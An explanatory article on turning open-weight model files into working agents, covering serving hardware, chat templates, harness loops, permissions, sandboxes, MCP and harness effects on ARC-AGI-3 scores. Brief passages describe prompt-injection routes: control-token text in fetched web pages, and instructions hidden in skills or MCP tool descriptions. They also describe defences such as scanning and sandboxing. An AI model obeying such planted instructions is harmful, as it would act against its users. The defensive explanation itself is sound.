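# From model weights to working AI systems: harnesses, serving, adaptation and engineering skill

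## From a file of weights to a working AI system

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers for each request. Others publish them. A model whose weights anyone may download and run is called an open-weight model, even if its training data and code are not public, as is usually the case. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none of them came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source systems.

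Anyone who has a copy of the weights and wants to use them (a holder, from here on) needs other software to run them. That software has to load the weights onto suitable chips, feed text in, turn the output back into text and act on it, for example by opening a document or sending a reply.

### What the download holds

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives a sense of scale. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and nearly all of them take up 4 bits each. The size follows directly:

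2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 × 10¹² bits

11.2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

At the traditional 16 bits per parameter, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is slightly more than 4 bits per parameter would require. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters. This raises the storage needed to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1.49 terabytes in total. The remainder is probably layers that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

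All of this has to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token of text passes through only 16 of them. Computing a token uses about 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts must still be stored because the next token may need different ones. An eight-GPU server built on NVIDIA's B200 chip has about 1.44 terabytes of GPU memory, which is less than the size of the file. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, a release post from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, therefore gives 16 B200 GPUs as the minimum and reports that the model barely fits on one eight-GPU server of the newer B300 type. These figures don't include working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and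 the number of people served at once.

Moonshot published the weights of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

A release of this kind also includes some small but important files: a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer, a chat template and a licence. The licence can restrict commercial use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, under K3.1 Pro's terms, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

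### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer types: find out why the login test fails, and fix it.

The message goes to a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its input and determines when it stops. The harness combines standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the programmer's message into a request. For a coding task, the tools might let the model read a file, edit it or run a command. The weights don't include these tools, so whoever holds the weights has to write a harness or use an existing one. Moonshot recommends its own, Kimi Code, in its model card. A native harness is one that a model's developer builds and ships for it. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

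The model takes in numbers, so the text must now be converted into tokens. A tokenizer cuts it into pieces, typically a short word or part of a long one, and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries. A few of these are control tokens, which don't represent text but mark where each part of the request begins or ends and whether it came from the standing instructions, the user or a tool. The chat template is the rule for placing them. For most open models, it is a short text pattern that turns the whole request into one string, which the tokenizer then processes. Moonshot instead wrote K3's template as a Python program that builds the sequence of tokens directly.

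The template must be followed exactly because a model has learned to respond to one arrangement of control tokens, and a misplaced token gives it an input unlike anything in its training. Mistakes can also create a security risk. If a web page fetched by a tool contains the text of a control token and the software treats it as a real one, the model could mistake the page's text for an instruction from the user. The tokenizer and the template's rules come with the model, but the code that applies them doesn't have to. vLLM's engineers wrote their own versions of K3's template in two programming languages, and these always treat user and tool text as ordinary content.

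Next comes the inference engine, the software that loads weights onto chips and produces text from them. vLLM is one such engine and SGLang another, and both are free. The engine runs the whole token sequence through K3's 93 layers, and out comes a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, controls how much chance enters: a low value nearly always picks the top-scoring token, a high one spreads the choice more widely. The engine draws one token, adds it to the sequence and computes the next, over and over, until the model produces a token that signals the end. The holder chooses the settings. Moonshot ran its published tests of K3 at *T* = 1.0, and for single-step questions it also cut off the least likely tokens, those outside the top 95% of the probability.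 A holder who picks other values may get somewhat different results from the same file.

Starting the engine takes one command. K3's command in the vLLM post names the model, spreads it over eight GPUs and switches on two K3-specific parsers. On release day, it worked only inside a software package the vLLM team had prepared, because K3 depended on unfinished versions of several other programs. To avoid this work, a holder can use a host, an organization that runs the model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. The holder then no longer needs the download, but relies on the host to have set everything up properly.

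K3 outputs a single stream of tokens, with regions for reasoning, the answer and any tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the harness executes. In this example, it would name the command tool and give the line that runs the login test. The engine's parser splits the stream into separate fields, and the engine can also rule out every token that would break the required format while the model is producing a tool call. With other combinations of software, the harness does this parsing. Formats differ between models, so in either case someone has to write a parser for the particular model.

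So far nothing has happened on the programmer's machine. The harness reads the call, checks whether its rules allow the command, runs it (ideally in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage) and captures the error message. It then sends a new request containing the entire history and the result. It has to send everything because the weights do not change between requests, so they keep no record of the last one. An engine may reuse saved computations from earlier requests, which makes the next step faster but does not change the model's input.

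K3 always produces reasoning before it answers, and Moonshot trained it on histories that included the earlier reasoning. The harness must therefore pass that reasoning back to the model at later steps, along with the answers and tool calls. This is called retained reasoning. The model card gives an example in which K3 lists five numbers in its reasoning, tells the user three of them, and is then asked for the other two, which it could only guess if the harness had discarded the reasoning.

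The cycle repeats as the model reads a file, edits a line and runs the test again. It ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps. Long tasks can also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once (1,048,576 tokens for K3). Many harnesses handle this by replacing a long history with a summary that fits, which is called compaction.

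By the time the login test passes, the programmer has used much more than a model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a model paired with a harness, because a model alone does not determine which actions are allowed, where the state of a long task is stored, or how anyone finds out that a step has failed.

### The layers around the weights

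The harness is the layer closest to the user. The next layer is serving, the work of running an engine quickly and cheaply enough for users to accept, and the chips are below that. The engine relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular type of chip. Switching to a new type of chip therefore requires someone to write new kernels.

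Holders of the weights can also change them. Post-training is further training after the main run that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. It can change a model a lot without making it bigger. K3.1 Pro is mostly K3 with much more post-training, though Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

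A holder needs evaluation to know whether any of this helped. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks in a test set that a system completes correctly. Differences between pass rates are measured in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with percentages. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, Moonshot AI reports 67.5% for K3 and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. By these figures, the gap is 8.5 percentage points, and K3 solved about 14% more tasks. A low pass rate may also reflect a poor set-up, so evaluators look for the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

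The remaining two layers, usage data and skill, are harder to download. Usage data records what people asked and where the system failed, and it accumulates with whoever runs a popular service. All the other layers require skill, some of which is tacit knowledge that people have not written down or cannot write down.

### Complementary assets

Economists call things like these complementary assets. They are what someone needs, besides the invention itself, to profit from it or make it useful, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. In "Profiting from Technological Innovation" (1986), David Teece used them to explain why inventors so often lose out to imitators. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets.

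One of his cases is the CT scanner. The British company EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973, with a long technical lead. But hospitals that bought such a complicated machine needed training, support and quick repairs. EMI could offer little of this, unlike competitors such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment. EMI lost its market lead within about six years and left the business soon after.

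Teece also separated generic assets, which anyone can buy and which need no tailoring, from cospecialised assets, where the invention and the asset depend on each other. Rented GPUs are fairly close to generic. A harness and a model that their developer tuned to suit each other are closer to cospecialised, even if both are free to download.

The distinction bears on the claim that open weights spread power. Publishing a checkpoint gives everyone the part of the system that costs the most to create and almost nothing to copy. If the other parts are scarce and large firms already own them, those firms gain the most from publication. If the other parts are cheap or free, the claim is much stronger. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, attributes companies' continued preference for closed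 systems less to the models than to the work of deploying, managing and governing them.

### How far behind the weights themselves are

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, still lead. The most careful general estimate is from Epoch AI, a research institute, which found in May 2026 that the lead had averaged four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard test sets) into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates them on many random resamplings of the benchmark data and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's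 estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

In the newer *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's rule resembles Epoch's stricter test, so the difference between his three months and Epoch's six may reflect rapid catching up, but the indices differ and his figure is for a single day, whereas Epoch averaged over five months. The date matters because K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag has grown by a day every day since.

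Both figures come from public benchmarks and released models. Developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best systems, which hides part of their lead. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese open model, on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on, and found it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers may send their questions to outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score.

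An average also hides differences between fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Some of that lag may be deliberate. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training and says this lowered the model's score on an internal test from 90.5% to 81%.

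For a holder with modest means, the larger omission is hardware. Mozilla derived its separate figure of 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete, and Tom's Hardware points out that this compares one hosted service with another. The comparison assumes that somebody has already solved the serving problem. Mozilla's own chart of what fits on which machine shows the best open model for a single server 10 index points below the top, and the best for a single GPU 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records Epoch's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. That is probably a better guide for someone with one machine than any figure of three or four months. Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators for serving K3.

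## How an agent harness works

The harness that fixed the login test ran a loop, and nearly every coding harness runs some version of it:

```
history = [instructions, tool definitions, task]
loop:
    context = assemble(history)
    output  = call_model(context)
    action  = parse(output)
    result  = execute(action)
    history = history + [output, result]
    if finished(output) or over_limit(steps, cost, time):
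        stop
```

Here `assemble` builds the model's input, shortening the history where necessary, and `parse` looks for a tool call in the reply. Only `execute` interacts with the outside world. Its result goes into the history even when it is an error message. An agent can recover from mistakes because the model's next input includes the failed command and the reason it failed.

A harness usually ends the task when the model replies without a tool call, so an agent can stop with the work half done. It can also repeat one useless command until the budget runs out. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found little agreement on how to prevent either problem. After three identical tool calls in a row, OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, asks the user what to do. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five, and it also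 has a model check for loops once a request has taken thirty turns. Hermes, from Nous Research, guards against stopping early by continuing the loop if the model has changed code and replies without having tested it. Pi, a deliberately small harness, has no limit and runs until the model stops calling tools.

### One tool or forty-three

mini-SWE-agent, written by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, needs only about 100 lines of Python for its agent. Its single tool is bash, the usual Linux command line. To read a file, the model has to write a command that prints it, and to change one, a command that rewrites the matching text. Every command runs in a fresh shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next. The history simply grows. This sparseness is useful for research. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub, runs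 models in mini-SWE-agent when it wants to compare the models themselves.

Commercial-grade harnesses are far larger. Claude Code has 43 tools, each with its own rules for validation, permission and display. OpenCode has 17 tools and about 578,000 lines of code, and Codex has 1.1 million lines. Much of this has little to do with solving the task. Excluding tests, roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop programs and a kit for other developers. In self-reported results from spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent solved at least 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Claude Code solved 72.7%. These scores don't show which harness is better because they came from different models at different times, but a hundred-line harness is evidently enough for a model to fix many bugs.

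The harness is also one of the easier layers for a holder to obtain. Ten of the eleven harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, have public source code. Barbaste and colleagues studied the other, Claude Code, through source code that leaked in March 2026, so their account of it may be out of date. A vendor can also stop developing its harness in the open, as Google did when it moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to a closed successor.

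### Tools and edit formats

The harness adds a definition of each tool to the model's input, with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. An editing tool might take a file path, the text to replace and the new text. The model produces a call with those arguments. The harness checks them against the schema, makes the edit and returns a confirmation or an error.

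A model may send the text "42" where a tool's schema requires a number. Hermes repairs such errors automatically, a feature its developers added after observing the output of open models. A reply that hits the length limit is more dangerous, because an incomplete call can still look valid and cause the tool to write half a file. Pi therefore rejects every call in a truncated reply. Tool definitions also take up room in the context window, so Claude Code loads only a core set and gives the model a search tool for finding the rest.

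Barbaste and colleagues consider the edit format one of the main influences on whether code changes are correct, though they didn't measure its effect. Claude Code's editing tool requires the text being replaced to appear exactly once in the file. If the model gets one space wrong, the tool finds no match, and if the text appears twice, the match is ambiguous. In both cases the tool returns an error and the model needs another step. OpenCode's editing tool tries nine increasingly loose ways of matching the text, which saves steps but may change the wrong passage. Codex uses patches, which list the lines to remove and add along with a little of the surrounding code.

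Models differ in which of these formats they produce reliably. Aider, one of the oldest open-source harnesses, has 13 formats and picks one according to the model. OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a patch tool copied from Codex instead of its text-replacement tool. It also has nine versions of its standing instructions and selects one by looking for strings such as "gpt-" in the model's name. A new open model whose name matches none of these strings gets the default, and somebody has to find out whether the default suits it. In Teece's terms, this tailoring to particular models makes a harness a cospecialised asset rather than a generic one.

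### Context compression

Because every call includes the whole history, the cost of a task grows faster than its length. If each step adds *d* tokens, then *n* steps process about

*d* × *n*² / 2

input tokens in total, so twice as many steps cost four times as many tokens. Measurements by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, give an idea of the scale. On one set of programming tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max ran for an average of 104 steps in mini-SWE-agent and took in 3.98 million tokens, while producing only 47,000. That's about 38,000 input tokens per step, which fits a history that grows by roughly 700 tokens each time.

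Claude Code starts compaction when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain. It removes images, has the model summarize the conversation and then restores up to five files to the context. Gemini CLI starts when the context reaches half the model's limit, and it keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. OpenCode merges new events into the previous summary under fixed headings, such as the objective and the relevant files. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found some form of compaction in all five coding harnesses it compared.

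When a summary leaves out a detail that matters later, such as how two parts of a program must fit together, no error message appears and the model carries on without it. Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's harness, reduces this risk by placing the user's earlier messages next to the summary, so the original request survives. Hermes keeps the full transcript on disk, where a search tool can still find it. Compaction may also discard the model's earlier reasoning, which some models need passed back to them.

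### Planning lists, subagents and skills

A planning list is a to-do list that the model writes through a tool. In the version Hu and colleagues built, the model submits the whole list at every update and may mark only one item as in progress. The harness checks the format and includes the current list in later prompts. The usual failure is that the list goes out of date, so the harness adds a reminder if the model hasn't updated it for several rounds.

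A subagent is a second run of the loop, with its own empty history, a narrower task and usually fewer tools. The main agent gives it instructions and gets back a report. If a subagent reads forty files to find one function, those files never enter the main agent's context. But the main agent has only the report to work from. If the instructions left out a requirement, or the report leaves out a doubt, the two runs can produce work that doesn't fit together. Subagents can also be expensive when they start other subagents, and several harnesses turn that off by default.

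Skills are written procedures, for example for diagnosing a failed build. The model's input initially includes only each skill's name and a short description, and a tool call loads the full text when the task needs it. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined use the same file format, SKILL.md, so a skill written for one can often work in another. A skill has no effect if the model never loads it, and loading the wrong one wastes space in the model's input. Because a skill's author can give the model instructions, Hermes scans skills for hidden commands before installing them and sorts their sources into levels of trust.

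### Permissions and sandboxes

Before executing a tool call, a harness may check it against a policy, validate its arguments or ask the user whether to proceed. It then allows or refuses the call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the field, groups these checks under control over a tool's lifecycle.

In Codex, a rule can allow `git status`, which only displays the state of a project, without allowing `git push`, which sends changes to a server. The rule's author can list both commands as test cases in the policy file, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. If a command needs approval, a separate model session can review it first. If that session doesn't give a usable answer, Codex treats the result as a refusal.

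Such rules compare text, but there are many ways to write the same shell command. Hermes removes quotation tricks and similar disguises before comparing a command with 47 dangerous patterns. A sandbox is a second defence, because the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach, however it is written. Codex has sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. OpenCode has none and allows most actions inside the project folder by default. Pi's developers deliberately left one out and argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users of either harness can run the whole program in a container, an isolated environment of the kind mini-SWE-agent supports.

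Standing instructions cannot replace these checks. OpenCode's description of its editing tool states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. They also found that none of the eleven harnesses instructs the model to refuse harmful requests. The developers leave that to the model's training and to filters run by the company that serves it. Anyone who runs open weights privately must rely on the training alone unless they add their own filters.

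### The Model Context Protocol

Many useful tools lie outside the harness, such as a company's database or its system for tracking customer requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared way to connect harnesses to them. Connecting ten harnesses to fifty services could take 500 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but MCP reduces this to 60 implementations because each harness and each service needs to support it only once.

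The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application, here the harness, and it runs a separate client for each server connection. A server is a program that makes a service's functions available as tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the name, description and argument schema of each tool. The harness adds these to the tool definitions in the model's input. When the model calls one of the tools, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the harness adds the result to the history like any other tool result. If a new server appears during a session, the harness has to rebuild its list of tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how the OpenDev harness does this whenever its tool registry changes.

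Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required a client and server to begin with a handshake and keep a session open. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) explains that this worked well on a single computer but badly for servers on the web, because the operator had to route each client back to the machine that held its session. The revision of 28 July removes both requirements, according to the protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. These changes break older software. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a new rule, intended to make future changes less abrupt, that gives developers at least twelve months' notice before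 a feature is removed.

Eight of the eleven harnesses support MCP. This helps people who use open-weight models, since a connector that a company builds for Claude Code will generally also work with OpenCode and whichever model runs inside it. But a malicious server could put instructions in its tool descriptions, which enter the model's input, and a large collection of tools can fill the context window. Hermes scans the descriptions for such instructions, and it replaces the tool definitions with a search tool when they would take up more than 10% of the window.

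### What each part adds

Barbaste and colleagues described how harnesses work but did not test them. To find out what each part contributes, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, which starts as mini-SWE-agent and lets the experimenter switch on one part at a time. Its tool registry adds tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files. They tested NanoHarness with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench.

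In a ProgramBench task, the agent can run a compiled program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Judging by the individual cases in the paper, the score is the average share of tests that the new programs pass. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen scored 42.88% and DeepSeek 45.14%. The table shows how each part changed the score, in percentage points, and the number of input tokens.

| Part added | Score, Qwen | Score, DeepSeek | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
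|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Planning list | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The general subagents followed the stages of a software project, from analysing requirements to repairing defects. With them, Qwen made 51% more tool calls and DeepSeek made 83% more, but the results got worse. The task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, ran both programs on the same inputs to compare their outputs, and reviewed the work before submission. Hu and colleagues designed these for this type of task. The 5.91 points therefore measure what a harness can add when an engineer knows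 the task in advance, and someone with a different task would have to do that design work again.

With compression, the runs used far fewer tokens but produced worse programs. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed requirements and details the agent still needed. This is plausible, and their figures help identify which stage of compression was responsible. They set the compression budget at 350,000 tokens, while an average call without compression contained about 38,000 for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek. If the budget refers to the length of a single prompt, the last-resort summaries can't have been common. The more likely cause is an earlier stage, which saves long tool outputs to a file and leaves only a short preview in the prompt. The runs also ended sooner, after 62 steps instead of 104 for Qwen and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek, which accounts for most of the saving in tokens.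 These results don't show that agents should do without compression on tasks that overflow the context window, where they would otherwise have to stop.

The effects of the individual parts don't add up to the effect of all the parts together. For Qwen, the tool registry alone added 4.57 points and the task-specific subagents alone added 5.91, which sum to 10.48, but all the parts together added only 7.37. For DeepSeek, the same two gains sum to 8.00, but all the parts together added 6.21. One reason is that the full version includes parts that lowered the score when used alone. Another is probably that some parts fix the same faults. If better file tools and a subagent that compares outputs would each have fixed a particular fault, using both gains no more on that fault than using one.

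The parts also change each other's effects. Compression alone shortened the runs, but in the full version, with subagents and other tools added, runs were 28% longer than in plain mini-SWE-agent for Qwen and 43% longer for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues tested each part alone and all of them together, but didn't remove one part at a time from the full version, so NanoHarness could score even higher without compression.

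The results have other limitations. The scores have no margins of error, so small differences between parts may be noise. Both models ran with their reasoning mode off, and a planning list might help less if a model already plans in its reasoning. To save money, the researchers allowed 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that gives some independent support for the value of good tools. In that experiment, software automatically improved a bash-only harness. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between steps, and not from changes to the standing instructions alone.

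Hu and colleagues also looked at what the agents did differently, and in particular at how often they ran the original program to see how it behaved, which they call probing. One task was to rebuild jq, a command-line program for searching and reshaping data in the JSON format. The agent in mini-SWE-agent made 133 probes, and its version passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests:

1,602 ÷ 6,491 = 24.68%

With NanoHarness, the agent made only 43 probes and passed 4,425 tests:

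4,425 ÷ 6,491 = 68.17%

That is a gain of 43.49 percentage points with about a third of the probes. Hu and colleagues attribute the first result to excessive probing, in which an agent examines many small details, misses the program's core functions and then has to rush to finish.

On calcurse, a terminal calendar program, mini-SWE-agent had the opposite problem. It made only 3 probes before it started writing and passed 61.74% of the tests, while NanoHarness made 45 and passed 75.18%. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, and gains as large as the one on jq are far from typical. Across all the Qwen runs, though, the task-specific subagents made very high and very low probe counts less common.

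## What happens when a harness drops reasoning and history

A model can't use information from earlier in a task if its harness leaves that information out of the next request. In 2026, this distorted the results of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems for general intelligence. OpenAI's models scored very badly, and the harness caused much of the problem.

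### The games and the score

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan several paths so that the ghosts hold switches open. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that every game has at least six levels, and that later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

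The score compares the number of actions the model took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the last level has six times the weight of the first. Most of the score therefore depends on the later levels, where the history is longest.

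There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Scores from different sets aren't interchangeable.

### What the official harness threw away

The official harness accepts one action per reply, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains, so a game of several hundred moves takes several hundred requests. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol between those requests.

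The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the short notes in its visible replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and at one character per cell the limit allows about

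175,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 42 grids

One level of the game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions. Even a player that efficient would, before finishing the level, lose access to its start and to everything from earlier levels.

OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings it uses in its own products. Compaction summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%; OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, which makes sense because a model that has its earlier conclusions in context doesn't have to reach them again before each move.

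These figures measure the combined effect of the two settings. Compaction helped here because the alternative was deleting old messages. Compression lowered scores in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which compared it with keeping all the messages.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests some models in two ways. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for OpenAI's flagship model on the semi-private set (costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

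| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

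The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter's gain ranges from 35.9 percentage points at max effort to 80.5 at low, and its run is cheaper in every row. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the public and semi-private games it solved under both conditions. The best run still cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

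Reasoning effort matters a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the other. This fits OpenAI's account, since a model that has to work out the game afresh on every turn benefits from thinking harder each time. Oddly, the last row shows Astra doing better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

That row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the gain. The score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting really switches private reasoning off, there is nothing to retain, so most of the gain would have to come from how long histories are handled. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately, so this is only an inference. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test once.

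### An external log instead of a longer memory

A harness can also save the history outside the model's context and let the model look things up. In PRO-LONG, built by Fox and colleagues, the harness adds an entry to a text file after every action, recording the action's number, the level, the model's plan, the action itself and the resulting grid. The harness never summarizes or deletes anything. The file can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than fits in a context window, but the model reads only the parts it needs. It can search for every change in the score, or write a Python simulation of the game, replay all the logged actions through it and check whether the predicted grids match the real ones.

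On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored an average of 18 percentage points higher than the same kind of coding agent without the log, across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

The log was of little use without good tools for searching it. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1% with the log, slightly less than the ordinary agent scored without one. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%. Tools for writing and editing files added the last 2.9 points.

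Fox and colleagues also tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, lowering the point at which compaction starts from 1 million tokens to 100,000. With PRO-LONG, the score changed by no more than 0.3 points. Without the log, it fell by more than five points. Each setting was run only once, but the result is good news for people who run open-weight models with little GPU memory, because a text file on disk needs far less of it than a long context does.

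Small open models have used a similar approach. According to ARC Prize (2026), the winner of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition runs Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B locally and gives it the game state as Python variables to use in the code it writes. The harness still deletes the oldest messages. Its developers at Tufa Labs found that the model did better when it improvised than when it had hand-made tools.

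### The Strands run of Claude Opus 5

Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, adopted the log and the code execution from PRO-LONG. Its harness writes the current grid to one file and appends it to another, `logs.txt`. The model searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves a list of moves to a third file, and the harness carries them out. When the moves run out, the published code starts a new agent with an empty conversation, so anything the model learned earlier has to come from the files.

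Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness, used with Claude Opus 5, completed every level and scored 99.95%. The model wrote 734 scripts in the process. Strands Agents attributes the difference between this score and the model's official 30.16% to the harness.

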